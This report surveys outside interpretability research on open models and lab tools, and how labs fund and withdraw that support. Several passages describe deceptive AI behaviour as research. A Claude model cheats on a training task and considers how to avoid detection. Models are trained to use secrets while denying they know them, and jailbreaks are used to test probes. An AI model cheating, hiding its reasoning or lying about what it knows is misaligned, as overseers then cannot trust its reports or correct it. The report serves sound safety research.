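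Who pays for this is less clear. Decode accepts public donations for Neuronpedia and its SAELens library, and has also asked for money on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. In the comments on Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Nanda wrote that he expected to cover at least part of a request for computing, though nothing there suggests the money was Google's. Johnny Lin, who runs Neuronpedia, has since closed an older Manifund appeal, explaining that it no longer reflected the site's situation. None of this shows how much Decode spends or how long its money will last.

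Lin's 2025 posts about working with Anthropic thank its researchers for their time but don't mention any payment. Anthropic's staff spent much of that time helping Decode and other groups implement the method properly. If Anthropic has supported the public tools mainly through staff time and fellows' stipends, it has spent fairly little money to get a public service for its research that is free to use.

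Anthropic's interpretability team kept working on circuit tracing after it released the library, and extended the method to attention. The release is therefore weak evidence that the lab was moving exploratory research outside. Fixing bugs, supporting new models and answering users' questions clearly did move outside. That work rarely leads to a paper, and a lab has little reason to do it for other companies' models.

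Decode could run out of money or lose its few key developers. Other people could then take over Neuronpedia's code, which Decode licenses for anyone to reuse. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the code's release in March 2025, along with 4 terabytes of datasets. The public website is harder to replace because someone has to pay for servers that generate graphs on demand. In June 2025, the site was handling a record 100,000 automated requests a day, and it doesn't charge researchers who need a higher limit.

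Other libraries offer alternatives for parts of the work. EleutherAI has one that can draw attribution graphs and another for training cross-layer transcoders on modest hardware. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a newer library that covers both, had support from Germany's research ministry.

### Later tools on Neuronpedia

Several labs publish interactive versions of their interpretability research on Neuronpedia. In almost every case, visitors can use the technique on an open-weight model but not on the lab's commercial models.

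| Tool | Developer | Model available on Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant Axis | Anthropic | Llama 70B |
| Natural language autoencoders | Anthropic | Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Circuit tracing with attention | OpenMOSS, Fudan University | Qwen3 1.7B |
| Weight-sparse transformer viewer | OpenAI | An experimental model trained only on Python code |

The Assistant Axis, released in January 2026, is a direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual character as a helpful assistant. Limiting movement along that direction makes Llama less likely to drift into harmful or flattering answers during a conversation. Visitors can compare the limited model with the normal one and try to break the limited one, which Chanin and colleagues say is possible. Anthropic also published a paper and code.

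Natural language autoencoders followed in May. They resemble SAEs, but represent an activation in plain English instead of as a list of features. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have preserved much of the original's information.

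In *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic reports using the technique on its own models. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the texts indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. The researcher with the dishonesty detector would like to have this sort of evidence, but she can't check it. Anthropic released the training code and finished autoencoders for "popular open models", so outsiders can test the technique but can't repeat what Anthropic found in Claude.

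She would have good reason to want a check. Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the verbaliser can confabulate, giving an explanation that is wrong. If its text describes Gemma as hiding something, that might reflect Gemma's activations, or the verbaliser might have made it up. Lin and Chanin asked outsiders to develop reliable tests for confabulation.

The free service would be enough for a first study. By default, Neuronpedia allows each user 120 requests an hour, and each request can cover up to 16 tokens. At that rate she could examine one short passage from each of 2,000 false answers in about 17 hours, but only at layer 41 of Gemma or layer 53 of Llama. For any other layer, she would have to train her own autoencoder with Anthropic's code. Neuronpedia has offered to host autoencoders made by outside researchers.

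## What have outside researchers found with these tools?

When Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, it credited the first suite with enabling safety research on hallucination, finding secret information in a model, and training safer models. Google DeepMind chose those examples itself. Other researchers have used the same SAEs to show where they don't help.

### Known and unknown names

A language model asked about a basketball player who doesn't exist may respond "I don't know" or invent a birthplace. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the features that determine which response the model gives.

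They took players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and tested what Gemma 2 knew about each. A name counted as known if Gemma got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then ran the names through Gemma Scope's SAEs at every layer and scored each feature:

s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

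Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown names it was active on from the share of known ones, so a feature active on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8 for players. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, so if this feature scores only 0.1 for songs, its overall score is 0.1. Reversing the subtraction finds features for unknown names. The best of these was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men".

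Next, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model declined to answer almost every time when they steered it with the unknown-name feature. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Steering with the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but it did make the model give a made-up answer about a fictional player called Wilson Brown. Because the steering was strong, at about twice the length of a normal activation, they also steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength for comparison.

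They also found a likely mechanism. Some of Gemma's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry facts from a name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers turned up the unknown-name feature, those heads attended less to the name.

This study depended heavily on having SAEs for every layer, since nobody knew beforehand which layer to search. The team repeated the main findings on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, a similar suite from outside Google, though the effects on refusals were weaker there and in Gemma 2 9B. The team also found a feature that separated Gemma's correct answers from its mistakes with an AUC of 0.732, meaning it ranked a random correct answer and a random mistake in the right order 73.2% of the time. That feature came from a third party's SAE, because Gemma Scope had none for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

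The researcher with the dishonesty detector could use features like these to rule out honest ignorance. But the main comparisons were with random features, so they don't show that an SAE finds such a direction better than a linear probe would.

### Secrets that a model denies knowing

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to dishonesty by training models to use information while denying that they had it. One model hinted at a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another obeyed an encoded instruction without revealing it. A third tailored its advice to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender.

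A smaller language model then played the auditor and tried to guess the secret. Showing it every active feature would have swamped it, so the team ranked the features by

score = average strength × log(1 / d)

where d is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. With natural logarithms, a feature with strength 10 that is active on 10% of text scores about 23. A feature with strength 4 that is active on only 0.01% of text scores about 37, so the auditor sees the rarer one first.

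In ordinary conversations, the auditor usually guessed better with information from the SAEs than with only the question and answer. The logit lens usually helped too. This much simpler technique reads a middle layer as if it were the last one, to see which words the model would predict at that point. The auditor did better with lists of words than with written descriptions of SAE features.

When the team asked for the secrets directly, the best techniques didn't need the model's internals. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In another, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation. These techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. The SAEs helped less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret leaves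 little trace in the activations. Hardly anything worked for the secret word until the team combined techniques, for example by also asking for the word in another language.

Cywiński and colleagues class both techniques as black-box but acknowledge that some of this requires more than standard access to a model. A company may not let customers write the beginning of the model's answer.

They also corrected an earlier draft that overstated how well the white-box techniques worked. They had trained two of the models only on material related to the models' secrets, which biased the activations towards those secrets. The team fixed this by mixing in at least ten times as many unrelated chat examples.

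The team chose Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B for this study partly because both had public SAEs. Google DeepMind can fairly cite the study as a use of Gemma Scope, but that citation alone wouldn't show that simpler methods performed best. The secret-keeping models may be more useful than the ranking of methods, because the team released them for others to test new methods on.

### Removing a concept during training

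For safer training, Google DeepMind cites work on concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which removes unwanted concepts while a model is being fine-tuned. The idea is that training can't build on a concept that is missing from the activations. If d is the concept's direction, with length 1, the usual way to remove it is

x_new = x − (x · d) d

If an SAE has merged two ideas into one feature, a researcher who wants to remove one of them may remove both. The toy activation in the Gemma Scope example was (3.1, 3.9). Removing the "red" direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, 3.9), so "triangle" remains. Removing the merged "red triangle" direction, (0.6, 0.8), leaves about (0.11, −0.08), so both ideas are almost entirely gone.

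The formula can use a direction from any source, so a good result with CAFT would not by itself show that SAEs work well. A fair test would compare SAE directions with directions from a simpler method and with random ones. Google DeepMind's announcement includes no figures for such a comparison.

### Do the SAEs beat simpler methods?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared two kinds of probes for detection, one trained directly on Gemma 2 9B's activations and the other on features from Gemma Scope. They trained both kinds on each of 113 datasets. Each dataset had a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical.

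They wanted to know whether SAEs would help someone who already had good tools, so they started with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear probe. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the choices. Picking the method on the test data would have been unfair, because with enough SAEs to try, one will probably come out ahead by luck.

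With plenty of good data, the SAE option was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. The team had expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, because a few meaningful features might be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers. They tried as few as two training examples, uneven mixes of yes and no examples, and wrong labels on up to half the data. None of these conditions gave SAEs a consistent advantage.

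Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations (random guessing scores 0.5). A dishonesty detector built on SAE features may therefore fail in new situations.

SAEs did help the team notice problems in the data. In a dataset meant to separate human from AI writing, a strong feature was mostly active on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary classifier revealed the same flaw, though. The remaining advantage of SAEs was convenience, since Neuronpedia already had tools for labelling their features.

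A check like this would have been much harder without a public suite. If Kantamneni and colleagues had trained their own SAEs, a defender could have replied that the SAEs were badly trained. They used Google DeepMind's, and compared the available sizes and settings before choosing among them.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. That dataset wasn't public, so Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was one of the few that favour SAEs. But they could test another explanation, that the ordinary probes had been too weak. SAE probes that used every token in a text won on 19.6% of datasets against ordinary probes that used only the last token. That fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could use every token too.

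The negative result applies to detecting a concept when labelled examples already exist. It doesn't show that SAEs are useless for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, and the researchers say they don't mean it as a wholesale critique. But a newer suite may not perform much better. The researchers compared eight SAE designs, including the Matryoshka design used in Gemma Scope 2, and the slight improvement in recent designs wasn't statistically significant.

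### Ambiguous sentences and planned words

Besides detecting concepts, outside researchers have traced how models handle ambiguous sentences. Hanna and Mueller (2024) did this in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, using a method of building circuits from SAE features that predates Anthropic's library. For example, the fragment "After the politician signed the bill" could be followed by a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or by "was", if "the bill" begins a new clause.

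In Pythia-70m, a very small open model, researchers found features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. At the word "bill", they switched the object features off and the subject features on, and changed the end-of-clause features. This reversed the model's preference, while changing random features had no effect. Features for both readings were active at once, so the model had not selected one.

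They then asked the larger Gemma 2 2B questions about complete sentences. For example, after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the right answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. Gemma got 83% right on one type of sentence and 71% on another. Yet the features behind those answers had almost no overlap with the ones it had used to process the sentences, and many simply favoured "Yes" or "No". A safety researcher could therefore be wrong to assume that a model reaches a correct answer the way a person would. The circuits were incomplete, however. On a measure where 1 means a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, the two Pythia circuits scored 0.20 and 3.48.

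When Anthropic released the circuit-tracing library, it invited outsiders to look for interesting circuits and supplied graphs it hadn't yet analysed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) is probably the most substantial study to use the library that year. It examines whether models plan words ahead without saying so, which matters for safety because a model that can do this might scheme without any sign of it in its written reasoning.

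Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test has the model complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an accountant", the model has to choose "an" before it reaches "accountant". They count this as planning only if an internal representation of "accountant" both causes the model to write that word later and shapes the words leading up to it. They object to the weaker standard of showing that a probe can predict a later word, because a model that always wrote the same word would meet it.

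Outside researchers tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them were good at choosing "a", but only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always wrote "a".

The graphs for the largest model contained "accountant" features that fed into features for saying "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". Raising them to five times their normal strength greatly improved a model's answers on examples it had got wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the "accountant" features seem to work mainly through later features and not by directly favouring "an".

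### How widely do people use the tools?

A third-party listing reported that the library by Hanna and colleagues had 2,210 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The count probably dates from around July 2025, since the listing gave the project's age as two months. A star is a bookmark, so the count indicates popularity but not whether anyone ran the code. The 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025 are better evidence of use, because each one required someone to run the method.

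Citation counts have a similar problem. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) cites the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper, and that citation would count whether or not its authors had run the suite. Download counts also leave out some influence. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* follows the library's version of the method but uses transcoders that its authors trained themselves.

At least eight papers from 2026 had run one of the released tools by early October, including Hanna and Ameisen's and *Circuit-Diff*. *CodeCircuit* (2026) used the library with Gemma Scope transcoders to judge whether code written by Gemma 2 2B was correct, based on the model's attribution graphs. It skipped prompts longer than 550 characters to keep the tracing manageable, so it covers only short problems.

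*BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, used the first Gemma Scope for its main results on Gemma 2. Gemma Scope doesn't cover Gemma 4, so the team had to train its own SAE for that model. It trained one of its other SAEs on a graphics card with 4 GB of memory, so a hobbyist can train a small, specialised SAE.

The other four study the tools more than the models:

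- *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 on every layer of Gemma 3 27B to check whether automatic feature labels hold up across languages, scripts and rewordings.
- *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 and argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, researchers could find some of the same concepts in the model's own neurons without training a transcoder.
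- *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) applies the first Gemma Scope to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, to test how precisely SAE features can control safety behaviour.
- *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses the first Gemma Scope as a reference for comparison with other SAEs.

These eight are only examples, but half of them check or improve the tools, which suggests that researchers don't yet take the tools' output for granted. Researchers also now use the tests behind the negative result. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reuses the probing datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* also tests SAEs on 113 probing tasks.

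Packaging affects who can use a release. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* needed some hand-written code to load Llama Scope because the software library it used didn't apply the suite's thresholds automatically. A less careful user could have got wrong results without noticing.

### Who was independent of the labs?

In most of the studies above with detailed results, people who made the tool also helped test it, although the term "outside research" suggests they didn't.

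| Study | Outside affiliations | Link to the lab that released the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Polytechnic University of Catalonia, Barcelona Supercomputing Center, ETH Zürich | Two Gemma Scope authors are co-authors |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Warsaw University of Technology, IDEAS Research Institute, Oxford | Three Gemma Scope authors advised the project |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Two Gemma Scope authors are co-authors |
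| Hanna and Ameisen | University of Amsterdam | Ameisen works at Anthropic, and Hanna did the work as an Anthropic fellow |
| Hanna and Mueller | University of Amsterdam, Northeastern, Technion | None listed |

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote Gemma Scope at Google DeepMind, are also co-authors on all three papers in the table that use Gemma Scope. All three came out of the MATS mentoring programme. Cywiński's team also included two authors from Anthropic and a third Gemma Scope author, Arthur Conmy.

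Of these papers, only Hanna and Mueller's had no author or stated mentor at the lab behind the tools, and its main results used SAEs for Pythia that had no connection to Google. An OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship did support Hanna, so OpenAI's grants to students helped produce the paper.

Having a toolmaker as a mentor probably improves a study, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan know where SAEs go wrong. But it makes a favourable result less convincing as independent confirmation, because the people who built the tool had an interest in its success. That interest is no reason to doubt an unfavourable result, such as the one in the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, on which Nanda was the senior author. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later reported a negative result of its own. Other researchers can also rerun the work, since the teams published their code and the SAEs are public.

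### Do findings on small models carry over?

None of these studies tested a current frontier model, and the largest Gemma model they used has 27 billion parameters. The 2026 evidence is about whether findings carry over from one open model to another.

Some findings hold across several models, while others don't transfer even between small ones. The main pattern in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* held on Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and a broadly similar one appeared on Llama 3.1 8B. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) found three attention heads in Gemma 2 2B that seem to specialise in facts that change over time, but the same method found no apparent equivalent in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B. The first study is about how well a tool's labels work and the second is about a particular mechanism.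 Mechanisms may plausibly vary more between models, but two papers aren't enough to establish that.

Hanna and Ameisen provide the most direct comparison with a model that was once at the frontier. Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when completing a rhyming couplet, represented the word "rabbit" before writing the second line and built the line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 985 opening lines. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often represented the rhyme early, but even they didn't shape the line to fit it. Someone who had studied only these open models could have concluded that language models don't plan their rhymes in this way. (Haiku differs from Qwen3 in its training as well as, presumably, its size, so scale may not be the whole reason.)

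The results on the simpler task are more encouraging. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed to write "an", yet they already had features that produced the right answer when the researchers strengthened them. A small model can therefore contain part of a mechanism before its behaviour shows it. The researcher with the dishonesty detector could likewise run her test on Gemma 3 at every size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If the detector steadily got worse as the models grew, she would have a good reason to distrust it on a frontier model without waiting three years to find out.

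## What happens when a lab changes its priorities?

The researcher could run that test because Google DeepMind had trained SAEs for every size of Gemma 3. Yet the team that released them in December 2025 had decided about nine months earlier to do less SAE research. It published a long explanation of what it stopped doing and why.

### Why Google DeepMind stepped back from SAEs

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether SAEs let them do anything useful that they couldn't already do. This had been hard to answer because nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE's features against. The team therefore compared SAE probes with linear probes on a practical task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

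They expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the activation, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. The probe can use every number in x, including numbers that reflect some accident of the training data. An SAE probe computes

score = v · f + c

where f is the list of feature strengths, c is another offset, and only k of the weights in v differ from zero. If k is small and the features match real concepts, the probe should have less chance to learn accidents.

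The training data mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. The team added jailbreaks to some prompts and gave others instructions that made an alarming request innocent. Each label depended on what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples, validated them on another 1,014, and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

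The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new data. An SAE probe with a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the new data. The team had predicted the opposite. The gap wasn't always large, and in the detailed results five features were enough to close most of it.

The team also checked whether it had used the wrong SAEs. For the first Gemma Scope, it had trained the chat model's SAEs on ordinary text formatted as prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Further training on real conversations closed only about half the gap between the SAEs and the linear probes.

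Another test suggested that the SAEs were losing information. The team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, and these probes also did worse on new data. In the toy example, the SAE reconstructed (3.1, 3.9) as (2.99, 3.98), leaving out (0.11, −0.08). If some of a model's evidence about harmful intent is in the part an SAE leaves out, nobody can recover it from the SAE's features.

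SAEs did help the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. Removing those differences slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect brackets. The team thought it could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

Smith and colleagues then deprioritised fundamental SAE research "for the moment". A member of the team explained in the comments that this experiment was only one reason. Other attempts to use SAEs, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues, had also failed, and the few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovering things nobody had looked for. The team guessed that the field had over-invested in SAEs. It still thought SAE research by others was worthwhile, particularly if they studied the method's limitations instead of pursuing small gains in accuracy.

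Marks, the Anthropic researcher who worked on the owl study, disagreed with part of this reasoning. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not produce probes that work better on new data. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs work. Another commenter pointed out that a linear probe learns from labelled examples of exactly the concept in the test, while an SAE might find the model's own, slightly different concept of harm, which could be more interesting.

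A team member replied that he would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had missed the right concepts. The objections limit what the experiment shows about SAEs in general, but several disappointing results on practical tasks were a reasonable basis for deciding what the team should work on next.

### A two-week check on exploration

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team turned this experience into a general approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The researchers gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They planned instead to choose problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure their progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

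The researchers had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and later thought they had made significant tactical errors by trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. They didn't know how accurate an SAE needed to be or what a small improvement would make possible.

The team now tries to get good evidence within two weeks on whether a new direction is working, and drops it if there are no signs of progress. Researchers who want to continue without a proxy task should set another time limit, but only once. At one check every two weeks, the three-year dishonesty project would face 78 checks. It might pass the early ones, since a detector's accuracy is easy to measure. The team also allows longer periods for inherently slow research.

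The team itself raised the question of whether it was under pressure to be more useful to its employer, and said it was not, because it had "a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact". Employees would find it awkward to say anything else in public. Still, people outside the companies, including Stephen Casper, had made similar arguments, and some of the evidence against SAEs came from outside Google.

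The new approach brings the team closer to Google's products, whatever the motive. One example is a search for strange behaviour in records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, which the model's safety report briefly discussed. The team also says it favours projects it is better placed to do than outsiders, because it has frontier models, their training data and plenty of computing power. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with more of the research that doesn't need those resources.

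The team anticipated the objection that major breakthroughs come from undirected exploration, and replied, "We think this might be true!" Its members disagreed about how much exploration to do but agreed that some of the field should do it. They expected curiosity-driven research to remain over-represented anyway, because many researchers enjoy it.

One commenter took the objection further and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. The team also wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and the commenter thought this sort of constraint would steer people away from deep discoveries. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious work. A third noted that curiosity had also helped produce the AI systems that now worry safety researchers.

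Google DeepMind's team describes a good example of slower exploration in its own post. Christina Lu led a MATS project, mentored by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. Her group spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before it found the direction that became the Assistant Axis. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the project might have gone nowhere if the group had started with a proxy task. It thinks Lindsey's team can reasonably explore this way because it has good judgement and early access to the internals of new frontier models. The outside fellowship gave Lu's group more time to explore than a two-week limit would have, though the mentor came from a lab.

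### The goal that another lab kept

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published on 5 December 2025, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Its author is on OpenAI's interpretability team but was giving a personal opinion.

One argument for studying a model's mechanisms is that behaviour alone sometimes can't settle what the model is doing, for example whether it is scheming. In those cases, each experiment on the model's outputs gives only a little information, like printing one value at a time to find a bug. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

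The other argument is that a researcher who knows why the dishonesty detector works has a better idea of which changes to a model would break it. A linear probe may be almost perfect today and then stop working on a later model without warning. Google DeepMind's experiment tested probes on new prompts but used the same model throughout, so it doesn't show whether they would still work on a later one.

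The post also disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each containing 64 channels. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. As the post acknowledges, the comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing model.

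Every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests. The author takes this to mean that plenty of progress is left to measure, but it also helps explain why Google DeepMind lost patience. A critical commenter doubted that anyone could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter added that once researchers settle for partial understanding, it's unclear how ambitious interpretability differs from the pragmatic kind, but still wanted the ambitious work to continue because it seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

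When Google DeepMind changed course, a rival lab was still working on the question it dropped. Anthropic was also continuing with circuit tracing. Outside researchers weren't the only people working on the question, and they probably weren't the best equipped.

### Why release tools for a method you have stopped developing?

Two weeks after that defence appeared, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the largest set of SAEs it had published. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team wrote that it still hoped the tools would be useful to the community.

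On a generous reading, the team kept a line of research open to people who disagreed with its decision to deprioritise SAEs. Without the release, outsiders who still believed in SAEs would mostly have had older models to study. The team also seems to have put real effort into the release rather than just publishing leftover work. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, the same month as the negative results, so nearly all the work must have followed the decision.

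Gemma Scope 2 builds on the spring experiments, which had shown that training SAEs further on real conversations was an easy way to improve them. Its chat versions were made this way. It also uses a Matryoshka loss, which Smith and colleagues had called an optimistic sign.

The less generous reading is that Google DeepMind passed on to others a method it no longer rated highly enough to develop. An exchange from the spring gives this some support. The team had shared an early version of a penalty on features that are active too often, and a commenter worried that it might break up features the model really does use all the time. A team member thought something like this was plausible, and said the team would probably have checked more thoroughly if it had been continuing with SAEs. A similar penalty is now part of Gemma Scope 2. The team may have checked it since then, but users shouldn't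 assume that a rare feature is more faithful to the model than a common one.

The two readings are compatible because the team's opinion of SAEs depends on the job. It considers them powerful for discovering unexpected things in a model, but a poor choice when researchers know what they are looking for and can build a dataset. Someone with an open-ended question can use the suite just as its makers would. The researcher with the dishonesty detector already has a specific question, so the makers would advise starting with a linear probe.

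This comes closest to a documented case of a lab stopping exploratory work and then helping others continue it. But the team stopped because the results were disappointing after more than a year, and nothing suggests that it stopped because of a release schedule. Google DeepMind also did some of the most expensive work, training the suite, in-house and left the research on it to others. The case doesn't fit very well with the idea that labs send slow projects outside to protect them from product deadlines.

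### When labs took back access or money

A lab that loses interest in a method can leave its open tools available for others to use, but researchers who work with closed models need the company to keep running them.

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, an early programming model. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts and suggested that the true number was higher. Researchers needed Codex to check those papers' results, because if a newer model gave a different answer, they couldn't tell whether the paper was wrong or the models differed.

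OpenAI partly backed down from its plan to shut down Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* quotes the company's promise to "continue to support it for researchers!" OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute fault in one of the Codex models on 2 June, so that model was still running ten weeks after the planned shutdown. But researchers had to apply for OpenAI's approval, and the company promised access only "for a limited period of time".

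At the time, OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months. Over three years, the researcher with the dishonesty detector would have lost a fixed version at least eleven times.

OpenAI's credit programme had a milder interruption. In *OpenAI Researcher Access Application Disappeared from SurveyMonkey Apply*, a user of OpenAI's forum reported that an application submitted about four weeks earlier had vanished. Another user quoted a notice dated 4 November 2024, in which OpenAI said it had paused applications while it updated its processing system and expected to resume reviews in December. Applications reopened on 3 February 2025, according to OpenAI's programme page.

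The notice covered applications, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI cancelled credits it had already awarded. A three-month delay is still awkward for a student with a thesis deadline. OpenAI also doesn't extend or renew credits after 12 months, so longer projects need another source of access.

Grants have survived changes in priorities better. OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power over four years, according to The Next Web, but dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Both of the team's leaders had left, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Six months later, the University of Oxford announced a Superalignment grant to fund Constantin Venhoff's doctoral research.

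OpenAI had probably chosen the recipients before it dissolved the team, because it had promised decisions within four weeks of the application deadline. Even so, the grants went ahead after the team was gone, and they were safer than OpenAI's much larger promise to its own staff. The University of Virginia received $200,000 for one of 50 projects chosen from 2,700 proposals. OpenAI asked recipients only for a short email each quarter and public results at the end, so the projects could continue with little attention from the company.

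A fund with several donors can also continue after the organisation that runs it closes. The Meridian Institute, which managed the AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it would wind down, but the Frontier Model Forum later announced new awards from the fund. Four companies and several philanthropic donors had paid into the fund, so it didn't depend on one lab's plans.

On 31 October 2025, Google said it would take Gemma off AI Studio, its site for trying out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had made up damaging stories about her. The removal had little to do with research priorities. VentureBeat reported that Google's stated aim was "to prevent confusion" and that Gemma remained available through the API.

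This didn't satisfy Senator Blackburn, who wrote to Google's chief executive that developers had already exported the weights into hundreds of applications on platforms Google didn't control (Blackburn, 2025). She saw that as a failure to contain the model, but it is reassuring for interpretability researchers, because anyone with a copy of Gemma could keep reading its activations after Google removed it from AI Studio. Seven weeks after the removal, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the same model family.

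### Did the pauses of 2026 affect academics?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work between July and September 2026, after security incidents involving their AI agents. OpenAI halted some training of its latest models, and in September it also halted testing and tool use with its most capable ones. Anthropic temporarily stopped external cyber evaluations, which probably affected invited testers more than academics.

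Researchers with ordinary credits use models that are already on sale, and there is no sign that they lost access. Axios reported on 29 July that OpenAI was widening free access for academics, and OpenAI's credit programme still invited applications on 8 August. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reported on 17 August that the company was announcing grants for research on AI's economic and social effects. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship began in mid-September.

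Over these few months, the labs' programmes for outside researchers seem to have continued while part of the labs' own work stopped. However, an open application page doesn't prove that anyone is processing applications, and a longer pause might have had different effects. Outside researchers could also lose out indirectly if a company delays a model they had hoped to study.

### What a lab can and can't take back

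Here is how quickly each kind of support could end, and what researchers would keep.

| Channel | What the lab can withdraw | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| API credits | New awards, and the account of anyone it believes has broken its rules | Immediately | Data already collected |
| A closed model | The model itself | Three days' notice for Codex | Saved outputs that nobody can reproduce |
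| Fellowship | Mentors' time and the next cohort | Within months | Papers, code and the fellows' skills |
| University grant | The next round of money | Usually when the award ends | Money already paid, and the university's own support |
| Model on a website | The web page | Immediately | Copies of the weights, if the lab released them |
| Gemma and Gemma Scope | Official downloads and future versions | Immediately for new users | Existing copies |
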